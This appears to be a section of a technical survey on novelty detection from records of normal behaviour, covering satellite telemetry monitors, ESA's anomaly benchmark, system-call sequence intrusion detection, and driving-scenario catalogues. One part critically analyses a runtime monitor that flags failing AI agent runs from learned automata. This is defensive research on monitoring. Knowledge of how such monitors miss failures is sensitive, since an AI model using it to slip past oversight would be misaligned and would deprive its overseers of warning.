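ATHMoS keeps two models of each parameter. The long-term model covers one year, so it includes seasonal changes. Every week ATHMoS drops the oldest week of data, adds the newest and retrains the model. The short-term model covers one month, and ATHMoS updates it daily in the same way. When ATHMoS retrains the long-term model, it leaves out earlier high-priority detections so that a recognised fault doesn't become part of the record.

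Both models score each new window. A behaviour that is common this month but new for the year should score low on the short-term model and high on the long-term one.

ATHMoS raises high-priority alarms only for deviations that also appear in neighbouring windows, so a single high score is not enough. Each half-hour of data falls into three overlapping windows, so even a brief disturbance can meet this condition if it is strong enough to change the statistics of all three.

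These precautions matter because even rare false alarms add up across many parameters. Schlag and colleagues calculate that one false alarm per parameter per year would mean more than 200 a day on a satellite with 80,000 parameters. In an early trial on about 800 parameters, a plain 90% threshold flagged many normal periods. After the team required all overlapping windows to exceed the threshold and combined the two models, almost no false alarms remained, and ATHMoS still found the true anomalies.

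Helmsauer and colleagues report that ATHMoS found all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed for most continuous parameters, such as voltages and temperatures. They don't say how many anomalies there were, and they give no false-alarm rate, so the result is hard to compare with others. They do describe several kinds of parameter that caused trouble:

- Smooth periodic signals, such as a satellite's position, triggered false alarms at the edges of the analysed period. The cause was the smoothing method, a Fourier transform, which distorts a signal that stops partway through a cycle. It also spread real novelties over too long a time. A filter that works on short stretches of the signal (Savitzky-Golay) nearly eliminated the false alarms at the edges.
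- Status parameters often change on a schedule unrelated to the orbit, so 1.5 hours is too short to judge them. The team plans to use 24-hour windows that start every eight hours.
- Counters rise steadily and sometimes reset, which smoothing turns into misleading shapes. ATHMoS now records the smallest and largest jumps between consecutive values and how long the value stays constant.
- Fuel consumption should never decrease, but sensor noise makes it appear to. For such parameters ATHMoS uses percentiles of the jumps, which a few noisy readings affect less than they affect the extremes.

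Engineers can also mark a false alarm as normal for the next retraining, but a rare event provides too few examples to change the model.

### ESA's anomaly benchmark

Each of these teams tested its monitor on its own satellites and faults. To allow a fair comparison, *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) provides real telemetry in which engineers marked the unusual events. Mission 1 covers 14 years and contains 118 anomalies and 78 "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and resets. Mission 2 covers three and a half years and contains 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. In the standard test, programs train on the first half of each mission and are scored on the second. The first half also contains anomalies, so it isn't a clean record of normal operation.

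The main measure is the event-wise F0.5 score, which combines precision P, the share of detections that match a marked event, with recall R, the share of marked events that the program finds:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

The benchmark also lowers the precision of programs that flag a lot of normal time. The formula gives precision more weight than recall because false alarms create so much work for engineers. A program with a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424 scores 0.786, although it misses more than half the events. With the two values swapped, it would score 0.48.

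On a small set of six channels from Mission 1, a simple nearest-neighbour method found 75% of the events but scored below 0.001 because it raised so many false alarms, mostly due to noise and irregular sampling. This method compared readings without first summarising whole periods, so the result is weak evidence about ESA's detector or ATHMoS. The best score, 0.786, went to an adapted version of Telemanom, a neural network from NASA that predicts the next values and flags large errors. Without a final step that prunes weak detections, the same network scored only 0.178, so on this data deciding which errors to report mattered as much as using a deep network.

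A simple method, an isolation forest applied to windows of readings, scored highest on the small set from Mission 2, at 0.949. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points that it can isolate in a few splits as outliers. Despite this score, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues concluded in the journal version, *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, that widely used algorithms are "not yet suitable for effective deployment".

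Brancato, Lucchetti and colleagues later used a simple distance in *Towards Adaptive and Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* to compare the latest 100 samples with the most similar stretch of the preceding 750. Their method slightly outscored Telemanom on the small set from Mission 1 and clearly outscored it on Mission 2. It processed each set in under 20 seconds, while Telemanom took more than an hour on a slower computer. However, the team chose the window lengths using scores on the same benchmark. Also, because the record holds only 750 samples, a fault that persists soon becomes the standard of comparison.

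Using all the channels is much harder, and here the best results are from 2026. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, retrain their monitor every month on the previous month's data. For Mission 1 they use a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sequences. For Mission 2 they combine LOF (weight 0.7) with the distance to the nearest cluster centre (weight 0.3).

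| Method | Channels | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom, neural network (Kotowski and colleagues; Mission 2 figure from Brancato and colleagues) | small set | 0.786 | 0.842 |
| Windowed isolation forest (Kotowski and colleagues) | small set | under 0.001 | 0.949 |
| Distance to recent samples (Brancato and colleagues) | small set | 0.801 | 0.971 |
| Best methods of 2024, as cited by Alcarria and colleagues | all | 0.061 | 0.241 |
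| Monthly retraining (Alcarria and colleagues) | all | 0.700 | 0.698 |

The improvement in the last row is large, but the two all-channel tests differ. Alcarria and colleagues scored their monitor from the second month onwards rather than only on the second half of each mission. They also chose the type of model for each mission after studying its complete data, which a real operator would not have had. On Mission 2 their monitor flagged about a fifth of all normal samples, far too many for routine use.

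Programs that learn from labelled anomalies can also score well. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) describes an entry in ESA's public competition that extracts typical shapes from known anomalies. The entry scored 0.931 on the public leaderboard and 0.853 on the private one. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues found that deep networks trained on labels beat two simple statistical methods when both used all channels. Their figures may be unreliable because one row of results appears under both missions. Neither study shows that deep networks are better when only normal data are available.

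High scores on Mission 2 mostly reflect the detection of harmless events. Its small set contains mainly rare nominal events with sudden, large changes, which simple methods find easily. When Brancato and colleagues counted only real anomalies, their distance method and Telemanom both scored zero on Mission 2. On Mission 1, Telemanom scored higher, at 0.968 against 0.816, so the distance method's lead there had depended on counting detections of planned events as successes.

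## Sets of event sequences recorded from running software

A running program mostly produces events, such as opening a file or starting another program, whereas satellites and rocket motors produce numbers. A monitor can measure how far apart two numbers are, but two events are either the same or different, and "open" is not obviously closer to "read" than to "close". A record of a program's normal behaviour therefore needs something other than boxes or distances between averages.

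Forrest and colleagues used short sequences of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. The full list of calls in one run, called a trace, can be very long and will probably never recur exactly. But the order of calls within short stretches hardly varies, because the calls are at fixed places in the program's code.

The group monitored programs with special privileges, such as mail servers, because an intruder who takes one over can control the whole computer. These programs also perform a narrower range of tasks than a human user does, so their normal behaviour is easier to record. The method uses only the names of the calls and their order, ignoring timing and details such as which file the program opens.

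### Sliding a window along a trace

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, give a small example. In normal use, a program makes seven calls, where "mmap" maps a file into memory:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

A window three calls long slides along this trace one call at a time, which gives five positions. The first and last positions show the same sequence, so the record contains four:

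- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

In a later run, the sixth call is "mmap" instead of "read":

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, mmap, mmap

The last two of the five windows, "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap", do not match the record, so the mismatch rate is 40%. In the middle of a longer trace, the changed call would appear in three windows and could cause up to three mismatches.

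Neither the count nor the percentage works well for a server that runs for months. The count keeps growing, and a brief attack makes up a tiny share of such a long trace. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how much each new sequence differs from the closest one in the record:

distance(x) = the smallest number of positions at which x differs from any stored sequence.

The sequence "mmap, open, mmap" differs from the stored "mmap, open, read" only in its last call, so its distance is 1. The other new sequence also has a distance of 1. The trace's novelty score is its largest distance divided by the window length, here 1/3. With an alarm threshold on this score, small differences need not raise an alarm.

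Hofmeyr and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for this measure and rely on experiments to show that it works. One weakness is that an extra call at the start of a sequence shifts all the others. For example, "stat, open, read, mmap" differs from "open, read, mmap, close" in all four positions, although both contain open, read and mmap in the same order.

The window length sets the coarseness of the record. With very short windows, one of the attacks the group tested produced no mismatches. Beyond about six calls, the length made little difference to detection, but longer windows produce larger records that take longer to fill. Longer windows can also lower the score. If an attack replaces three calls in a row, a window of three can differ from the record in every position and score 1, while a window of six that contains the same three calls may score only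 0.5. Hofmeyr and colleagues used windows of ten calls to leave a margin for error.

### Pairs of calls or whole sequences

The 1996 version of the method stored lookahead pairs instead of whole sequences. For each call, it recorded which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to the end of the window. In an example with eight calls and a lookahead of three, changing one call produced mismatches in four of the 18 pairs, or 22%.

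Lookahead pairs are quicker to check, but they accept some sequences that never occurred. Suppose that normal runs contained these three sequences:

- open, read, close
- open, write, mmap
- stat, read, mmap

The sequence "open, read, mmap" is new, but the monitor accepts it because each pair of calls has occurred before at the same spacing: "read" directly after "open", "mmap" two places after "open", and "mmap" directly after "read". A monitor that recorded whole sequences would reject it. In sensor data, a box around the normal readings misses novelty in a similar way, because it accepts new readings that fall in its empty corners.

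Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji's 2008 review of the field, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, reports that whole sequences separated normal from abnormal behaviour better than lookahead pairs on some data sets. The pairs also gave good results on the original data and were more efficient.

### Records built by exercising a program on purpose

One way to record a program's normal behaviour is to run it in as many normal ways as possible on an isolated computer. For the mail program sendmail, researchers wrote 112 messages that varied in length, content, sender and means of delivery, and included forwarded and bounced mail. These messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls. In a sample of 10,000 calls, almost every new pattern appeared within the first 3,000.

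The resulting records are small. With windows of ten calls, Hofmeyr and colleagues needed 1,318 sequences for sendmail, 1,017 for the file-transfer program ftpd and 198 for the printing program lpr. The sendmail record took up 9,085 bytes and contains 53 different calls, which could form more than 10¹⁷ ten-call sequences. The program's code rules out most of those, but an attack could still produce many that are not in the record.

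The researchers then ran known attacks, some of which failed because the software had since received a fix. They also set up a forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts keep sending the same message to each other. The results for windows of ten calls were:

| Event | Program | Sequences not in the record | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| syslogd attack | sendmail | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| sunsendmailcp attack | sendmail | 25% | 0.6 |
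| decode attack | sendmail | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| lprcp attack | lpr | 9% | 0.5 |
| Attack on a configuration error | ftpd | 38% | 0.7 |
| Two failed attacks | sendmail | 22% and 33% | 0.6 |
| Forwarding loop | sendmail | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

All of these events produced sequences outside the record. The decode attack, which makes the mail system overwrite a file, gave the weakest signal, with only seven mismatches in some runs. The forwarding loop involves no attacker, so the method can also reveal ordinary faults.

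This experiment could not measure false alarms. The researchers defined normal behaviour as whatever their test messages produced, so normal behaviour could not cause a mismatch.

### Records built from live use

To measure false alarms, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded lpr while people used it for their own printing. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they traced 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers over two weeks and obtained 876 sequences. At the University of New Mexico, they traced 1,234 jobs on one computer over 13 weeks and obtained 569.

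Both records are much larger than the one from the deliberate tests, which held only 198 sequences even though the tests covered different file types, several printers, links to files and a file that did not exist. At least 678 of the 876 sequences from MIT were therefore missing from the test record. A monitor trained only on the deliberate tests would have encountered many unfamiliar sequences in its first days of service.

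A record built from live data may also already include an attack. The researchers knew of one attack on lpr, which requires 1,000 print jobs in quick succession. They could rule it out because the whole MIT laboratory never produced more than 200 jobs in a day, but the record could still include an attack they had never heard of.

The researchers next built records from 700 randomly chosen MIT jobs and tested them on the other 2,066, repeating the process 100 times. The monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day for the whole laboratory. Doubling the training data to 1,400 jobs cut this to about one a day. These rates are probably optimistic, because they set the threshold as high as they could while still detecting the one attack they had. Detecting a subtler attack might require a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

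When Hofmeyr and colleagues used the first 700 jobs instead of a random selection, the remaining jobs caused only six false alarms. Three came from attempts to print on a machine that lacked a file lpr needs to contact the printing service, and three came from printing a file through a link. They argue that only the last three were truly false, because the missing file was a real problem that needed fixing. In the random trials, one alarm came from a job so large that lpr ran out of disk space for its log.

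The two sites used the same program and operating system, but in one comparison their records shared only 141 sequences, which made up 40% of the New Mexico record and 29% of the MIT one. Using one site's record at another would therefore cause many mismatches. But the attack looked almost the same at both sites, producing 16 unfamiliar sequences against one record and 17 against the other, with 16 in common.

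### Attacks that leave the sequence unchanged

The method cannot detect an attack that does not change the order of the calls. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may cause no unusual calls in any privileged program. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss race-condition attacks, in which an intruder grabs a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it. But their 2008 review lists race conditions among the attacks the method had detected, so at least some change the sequence. An attacker may also imitate normal sequences on purpose.

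Another gap comes from ignoring the details of each call. Opening the password file and opening a harmless text file both appear in the trace as "open". Later researchers added these details to the record. Forrest and colleagues describe one such system that detected attacks better but ran four to ten times more slowly.

### Storing the set in a Bloom filter

A monitor that only has to check whether a sequence is in the record can use a Bloom filter, an array of bits for testing set membership, instead of storing the sequences themselves. *An Effective Payload Attribution Scheme for Cybercriminal Detection Using Compressed Bitmap Index* (2019) describes the standard version, which has an array of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions, each of which maps any sequence to a position in the array.

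To store a sequence, the program calculates its k positions and sets the bits there to 1. To test a new sequence, it calculates the positions the same way and checks those bits. If any bit is 0, the sequence is definitely not in the set, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, the program treats the sequence as being in the set.

This second answer can be wrong, because other sequences may have set the same bits. Storing n sequences sets a bit kn times, with some repeats. The probability that a particular bit is still 0 is then (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is approximately e^(−kn/m). A sequence that nobody stored passes the test only if all k of its bits are 1, so

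error rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With 10 bits per stored sequence and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and the error rate is about 0.503⁷, or 0.8%. At that size, the sendmail record would need 13,180 bits, or about 1,650 bytes, instead of 9,085.

A wrong "yes" from a Bloom filter is called a false positive. The term is misleading in a novelty monitor, where "yes" means that the sequence belongs to the record of normal operation, so a wrong "yes" makes the monitor miss a novel sequence. The filter never rejects a stored sequence, because all of that sequence's bits are set to 1. The monitor will still raise false alarms on normal sequences that nobody recorded, but the filter adds none beyond those that a complete list of the recorded sequences would produce.

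An error rate of 0.8% matters little if an attack produces many different unfamiliar sequences. Even with seven, the chance that the filter misses all of them is practically zero. But an attack that produces just one has a 0.8% chance of escaping detection. Repeating the attack does not make detection more likely, since the filter always classifies the same sequence the same way.

The filter also can't measure how far a new sequence is from the closest stored one, because it no longer contains the sequences themselves. Engineers can't safely delete an entry either. If they discover an attack in the training data and reset its bits to 0, they may also erase normal sequences that share those bits, which would cause false alarms.

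Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, used Bloom filters to monitor the contents of network traffic, recording short sequences of bytes instead of system calls. Five bytes have about a trillion possible values, so saving space is more important here than for sendmail. The filters also let different sites compare their records without revealing the traffic. Anagram keeps another filter for sequences from known attacks. A wrong "yes" from that filter has the opposite effect, because it makes a harmless sequence look like part of an attack and could contribute to a false alarm.

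### From sets to automata

Detectors still use sets of short sequences. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compares detectors on computers that run AI agents, including one that checks for unfamiliar six-call sequences. According to *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework for Host Intrusion* (2026), short sequences are also commonly used to detect ransomware and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Some of these systems compress the sequences further, which can discard fine details of behaviour.

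More elaborate models have not clearly replaced the simple set. The 2008 review cites an early comparison in which the choice of data affected the results much more than the choice of model. *Whetstones* (2026) describes later progress as being in what tools can observe rather than in how they detect attacks, and notes that several current tools mainly match events against rules. Deep networks can learn complex patterns in system calls, but *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025) points out that the computation they need limits real-time use on small devices.

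A set of short sequences records only patterns that fit within its window, whereas an automaton can represent longer ones, such as loops. An automaton consists of states and transitions between them, and each transition corresponds to an event. The monitor follows the transitions as the program runs and treats an event as novel if the current state has no transition for it.

A program's states are hard to work out from the sequence of calls alone. One solution is to record where in the code the program makes each call and treat these locations as the states. The 2008 review reports that automata built this way detected attacks more accurately than sets of sequences did, with fewer false alarms, and settled into a stable record about ten times faster.

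When the code locations are unavailable, a learning program can start with a prefix tree, a branching diagram in which every observed trace is a path from the root and traces share a path until they differ. The tree represents only the observed traces, so it would reject almost any new run. The program then merges states it classifies as equivalent, which makes the automaton smaller and lets it accept new combinations of events.

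Numerical data must first be divided into ranges, because an automaton works with a limited set of symbols. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine*, studied a router's attack detector that moves between states such as "safe", "warning" and "alert". Ranges that are too wide combine traffic conditions to which the detector responds differently, while ranges that are too narrow make the automaton needlessly complicated. The team used decision trees to find the boundaries, which in a simplified example divided traffic into fewer than 454 flows, 454 to 3,499, and 3,500 or more.

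For the router and an aircraft autopilot, this method produced automata that were more accurate than those built with boundaries chosen by experts and had, on average, 49% fewer states and transitions. Ayoughi and colleagues used the automata to check written requirements, not to raise alarms.

### Automata learned from AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned automata from 12 public collections of agent runs. They built a prefix tree and then merged all states the agent had reached through the same type of action.

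Suppose an agent receives a user's request, searches, edits, searches again and runs the code. The prefix tree has two "search" states. Merging them creates a loop between searching and editing, so the automaton accepts any number of repetitions. It also accepts a sequence that goes straight from the first search to running the code, which the agent never did.

The merged automaton therefore records only which action has directly followed which. This is much the same as a set of two-action sequences, and far coarser than the sets of six- or ten-call sequences in the earlier work. Cho and colleagues also removed most transitions that had occurred only once.

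The automata had just 7 to 43 states, and on each collection they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. On the collections tested, they also rejected every random sequence of actions and at least 99.9% of real runs whose actions the team had shuffled.

However, a run that fits the automaton may still fail. Cho and colleagues tested whether failed runs fitted less well than successful ones, and the result was about 0.50, no better than guessing. This is not surprising, because the training data included failed runs, so the automaton records what agents usually do, including how they usually fail, rather than only incident-free states. Failed runs also tended to repeat familiar actions instead of introducing new ones.

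The team therefore looked for signs of trouble within familiar behaviour. Their runtime monitor measures how much an agent cycles through the same states. They set the thresholds from the training runs and tested the monitor on SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix reported software problems. With the cycling measure alone, a threshold of 0.957 gave no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. A threshold of 0.750 caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct.

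The second result is much weaker than it looks. SWE-agent failed in 84.3% of the test runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would be right 84.3% of the time. About 63 of the roughly 400 test runs succeeded. The reported percentages imply about 45 false alarms, so the monitor flagged roughly seven out of ten successful runs.

The stricter threshold is more informative, since it caught about 38 failures without interrupting any successful runs. But it was tested on only 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

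Cho and colleagues also tested a version that combined the cycling measure with a minimum number of different states. They calculated its gain by dividing its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by the share of runs that failed. A gain of 1 means the alarms were no more accurate than alarms on randomly chosen runs.

| Collection | Type of task | Precision | Failures caught | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
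| SWE-agent | coding | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith | coding | 16.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 |

So many SWE-agent runs failed that precision had little room to improve. The monitor's F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and the share of failures caught, was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 achieved by raising an alarm on every run.

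Most SWE-smith runs succeeded, so a high failure rate cannot explain the results there. The monitor caught every failure with a gain of 1.00, which means it must have flagged practically every run. On the retail tasks it did slightly worse than random alarms. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that these automata are too coarse for cycling to distinguish one kind of run from another. Only the airline tasks show a clear gain.

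Loops indicate trouble in only some kinds of work. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, typically because the agent kept editing without making progress. In WebArena, a collection of web-browsing tasks, successful runs averaged 9.9 loops and failed runs averaged 6.4. A threshold learned from coding agents would therefore tend to flag the wrong runs in WebArena.

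Cho and colleagues predicted failures better with classifiers that also used message lengths, error rates and the probability of each transition. These classifiers ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 80% of the time on SWE-agent and 94% of the time on telecom support tasks. But they learned from runs labeled as successes or failures, so they need examples of failure, which a novelty monitor is meant to work without.

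## Catalogues of situations covered in testing

Methods based on boxes, neighbour distances and call sequences derive their categories from recorded data. Engineers can also choose the categories themselves and describe each situation in words or logical formulas, such as "slower vehicle ahead, left lane free". The record of normal operation is then a catalogue of situations that the system handled correctly in tests, and the monitor signals any situation not in it. Engineers can read the catalogue and the alarms, so they can see what is new about an unfamiliar situation. Most work on such catalogues concerns automated driving.

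### From requirements to a list

Mauritz, Howar and Rausch (2015), in *From Simulation to Operation*, proposed using material from a driver assistance system's development to keep it safe on the road. Mauritz (2019), in *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration*, then tried out a catalogue on an industrial prototype of a lane-change assistant, the part of a highway autopilot that decides when to change lanes. The method has four steps:

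1. Engineers go through the written requirements and pick out the terms they need. A rule against crossing certain lane markings, for example, needs terms for lanes and for types of marking. The engineers then rewrite each requirement as a logical formula.
2. A program translates the vehicle's raw data into these terms. For example, it replaces another car's coordinates with its lane and its position relative to the automated car.
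3. During simulated tests, the program logs every situation that occurs. It removes duplicates and keeps the situations from tests that the system passed.
4. On the road, the program translates each moment in the same way and looks for it in the catalogue. If it finds no match, it signals a novelty and saves the situation, together with those that led up to it.

The translation needs exact cut-offs. In the catalogue described in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023), a car "is in a junction" if the map shows a junction for at least 80% of the recorded moments. A pedestrian "crossed" if, at any moment, they were in the car's lane and at most 10 metres ahead, so the description leaves out someone who crosses 11 metres ahead.

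Mistakes in the requirements also carry over into the program. One requirement was that Mauritz's assistant prevent lane changes when the car was more than 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane. Every lane change takes a car further from the centre than that, so the program initially classified all of them as unsafe.

### How fast a catalogue grows

Suppose engineers describe motorway situations with six yes-or-no attributes: a slower vehicle is ahead, a left lane exists, the left lane is free, a right lane exists, the right lane is free, and an exit is near. This gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Each additional attribute doubles this number, so ten attributes give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

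Some combinations are impossible, because a lane that doesn't exist can't be free. Each side of the car therefore has three possible states (no lane, a free lane or an occupied lane) instead of four, which leaves 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 situations. Schallau and colleagues rule out impossible combinations by arranging attributes in a tree, where a detail such as "lane change" appears only under "multi-lane road".

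They tested how much of such a tree ordinary driving covers, using 100 five-minute runs in the CARLA driving simulator. They analysed each run from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it, which gave 1,104 hours of driving, and cut these into 113,767 segments. The hours overlap heavily, since the simulator ran for just over eight hours in total.

The segments covered every combination of road type, lanes and signs. Coverage fell to 48% when the combinations also included other traffic and pedestrians, and to 26% for the full catalogue, which added weather and time of day. This left 3,702 combinations unseen, though some may be impossible because the tree does not exclude every unrealistic combination.

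Most of the segments also came from a few common situations. In the version with 48% coverage, 15 of the 175 observed combinations accounted for three quarters of the segments, so more driving of the same kind would mostly repeat those 15.

### The dependability cage

A catalogue shows whether the developers tested a situation, but not whether the system is behaving correctly in it now. The dependability cage, which Rausch's group at Clausthal University of Technology developed, therefore pairs the catalogue with a second monitor. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* explains how the two work together.

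The qualitative monitor checks whether the system's chosen action is one that the requirements allow in the current situation, such as staying in lane or moving left. The cage also needs the quantitative monitor, because the qualitative one depends on the requirements covering the current conditions. If either monitor raises an alarm, the cage moves the system to a safer state and records data for the developers.

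### The lane-change study

Mauritz ran both monitors on the lane-change assistant. The project's engineers had written 24 simulated tests, which lasted 14 minutes and 48 seconds in total. They judged that the assistant had passed 22 of them, but the qualitative monitor gave it a pass on only 16. Of the eight tests the monitor marked as failed, three contained real faults during lane changes. Three others were marked as failed because the monitor lacked data about exit ramps, and two because the assistant treated unknown lane markings as absent while the monitor treated them as forbidden.

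The catalogue contained 77 situations from the 16 tests that the monitor had passed, including the two tests that the engineers had judged failures. In one, the assistant could not reach an exit through a line of closely spaced vehicles. The requirements did not prohibit staying in lane, so the monitor reported no fault. The logging program was also too slow to save every situation. Across all 24 tests it saved 266 of 301, counting repeats between tests, so the catalogue may lack some situations in which the system passed tests.

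Mauritz then compared this catalogue with four simulated drives in random traffic and with recordings from two German motorways, the A2 and the A39. The percentages below are shares of the moments in each drive, at about 20 to 30 moments per second.

| Drive | Length (min:s) | Different situations | In the catalogue | Not in the catalogue, correct behaviour | Not in the catalogue, incorrect behaviour |
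|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated track I, first drive | 10:37 | 567 | 14.92% | 85.07% | 0.01% |
| Simulated track I, second drive | 10:30 | 624 | 12.19% | 87.81% | 0.00% |
| Simulated track II, first drive | 10:48 | 488 | 15.58% | 82.25% | 2.17% |
| Simulated track II, second drive | 10:38 | 518 | 16.74% | 82.63% | 0.63% |
| A2 motorway | 5:53 | 1,078 | 0.68% | 96.62% | 2.70% |
| A39 motorway | 6:34 | 974 | 1.57% | 96.45% | 1.98% |

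On the A2, the catalogue covered less than two and a half seconds of a nearly six-minute drive. A new situation appeared about three times a second on average, compared with less than once a second in the simulations. Mauritz attributes the difference to engineers writing the simplest test that triggers the behaviour they want to check, such as a single slow car ahead, whereas real motorways are crowded. The A2 also has three lanes in each direction, and the tests modelled only two.

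The catalogue has too few entries to be useful as a live alarm. The alarm would sound almost continuously on the A2, yet the qualitative monitor found incorrect behaviour in fewer than 3% of the flagged moments. The result is more useful as a measure of how little the original tests resembled real traffic.

### Returning new situations to simulation

Mauritz used the log of unfamiliar situations from the A2 to write seven new tests. Each test had about ten other vehicles, which together made more than ten manoeuvres. The log gave other vehicles' speeds only relative to the automated car, but the simulator needed absolute speeds, so Mauritz had to choose one of many plausible values.

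The new tests increased the catalogue from 77 to 369 situations and its coverage of the A2 recording from 0.68% to 10.37%. How much a test added depended on what the catalogue already contained. The fifth test covered a large share of the recording by itself but added little, because earlier tests had already covered almost all the same situations.

The improvement is smaller than it appears. Mauritz measured it on the same recording that had supplied the tests, and did not repeat the comparison on the A39. The assistant behaved incorrectly in three of the seven tests. Mauritz kept the situations from those three because there were so few tests, so the larger catalogue no longer contained only situations from passed tests. Even with the larger catalogue, nearly 90% of the recording remained unfamiliar.

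New situations appeared more slowly as each recording went on. Mauritz takes this as a sign that simulation could eventually cover much of motorway driving, but warns that city streets may be different. Two recordings of about six minutes are weak evidence for this, and a flattening curve alone is not enough to estimate how many situations remain unseen. Everyday situations also dominate such recordings, so tests based on them improve coverage of dangerous situations only slowly.

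### Later versions of the cage

Later cages have not always included a catalogue. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) leaves it out because the project behind it, VanAssist, had not implemented one. The names of the two parts have also changed, and *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) calls them the "function monitor" and the "situation monitor".

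In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) replace the search for a matching situation with an "anomaly monitor", which uses neural networks such as autoencoders to examine camera images. They tried the cage on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera system classified it as a truck, the laser scanner did not recognise a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

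Aslam and colleagues tested the anomaly monitor by having a person lie down in the car's path. The perception system had been trained on images of pedestrians, but none lying down. The monitor flagged the scene and triggered an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception system on the recorded scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm, though this does not prove that the car would avoid the person. The team tested only these two scenes, gives no error rates, and has not yet tested the cage's automatic switch to a simpler perception system.

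### Detecting novel situations from formal descriptions

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center still use readable catalogues, but mainly to decide which data to keep. An automated vehicle's sensors can produce about 5 gigabytes per second, far too much to store and sort. In *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (December 2025), Saxena, Grundt and colleagues propose recording only what is new. Their catalogue is a set of logical descriptions S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ. A situation is novel if it satisfies none of them, and recording then starts and continues until one fits again.

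The catalogue starts empty, so at first the car records everything. Experts examine the recordings and write a description of each kind of situation they have enough data on. In the team's example, a two-lane motorway in CARLA, the catalogue has three entries: the car is in the left lane, the car is alone in the right lane, or another car is in the left lane at least 50 metres behind. Mauritz's catalogue lists individual combinations that occurred in tests, whereas one of these descriptions can cover a range of situations, including some that never occurred. An entry means only that the experts need no more data of that kind, not that the car passed a test.

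Readable entries are easier to check than a neural network. For example, a careful reader can notice that the published formula for the right-lane entry appears to use the boundaries of the left lane. The evidence so far is limited to example runs in the simulator, with no counts of false alarms or missed novelties. Saxena and colleagues plan tests on larger simulated and real data sets, and want to extend the method from single moments to sequences. DLR's *Scenario-based Monitoring* mentions a more direct safety use, in which the vehicle hands control to a driver when conditions no longer fit its specification.

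Real video is harder to describe than simulated traffic, because a program must first recognise the objects in it. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) converts video from a car's cameras into scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and the relations between them. It then searches sequences of these graphs for scenarios written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Engineers can use the locations of the matches to measure how well a data set covers each scenario.

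### Whether the same description means the same safety

If the developers tested one situation that fits a catalogue entry, the monitor accepts every other situation that fits that entry. But each class of scenario covers an infinite number of concrete test cases, as Neurohr (2025) points out in *Assessing Test Suite Quality for Scenario Classes in Automated Driving*.

The entry "another car in the left lane at least 50 metres behind" can cover both safe and unsafe lane changes, because the example by Saxena and colleagues describes cars by their positions and not their speeds. Suppose the other car is 60 metres behind. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, a lane change may be safe. If the other car is closing at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, it will draw level in three seconds.

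Four of Mauritz's original tests provide a real case of this kind. They used the same scenario, with the same basic road layout and traffic behaviour, but differed in details such as speeds. The qualitative monitor passed one and failed the other three because of faults during the lane change. Details outside a description can therefore determine whether a manoeuvre succeeds. The result does not show that the catalogue's entries are too coarse, because they describe situations in more detail than these scenarios do.

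Mauritz checked the catalogue by looking for situations that had passed in testing but in which the assistant later behaved incorrectly. Any such case would suggest that the description had merged situations that differ in an important way. Mauritz found none in the six drives and concluded that the descriptions were adequate.

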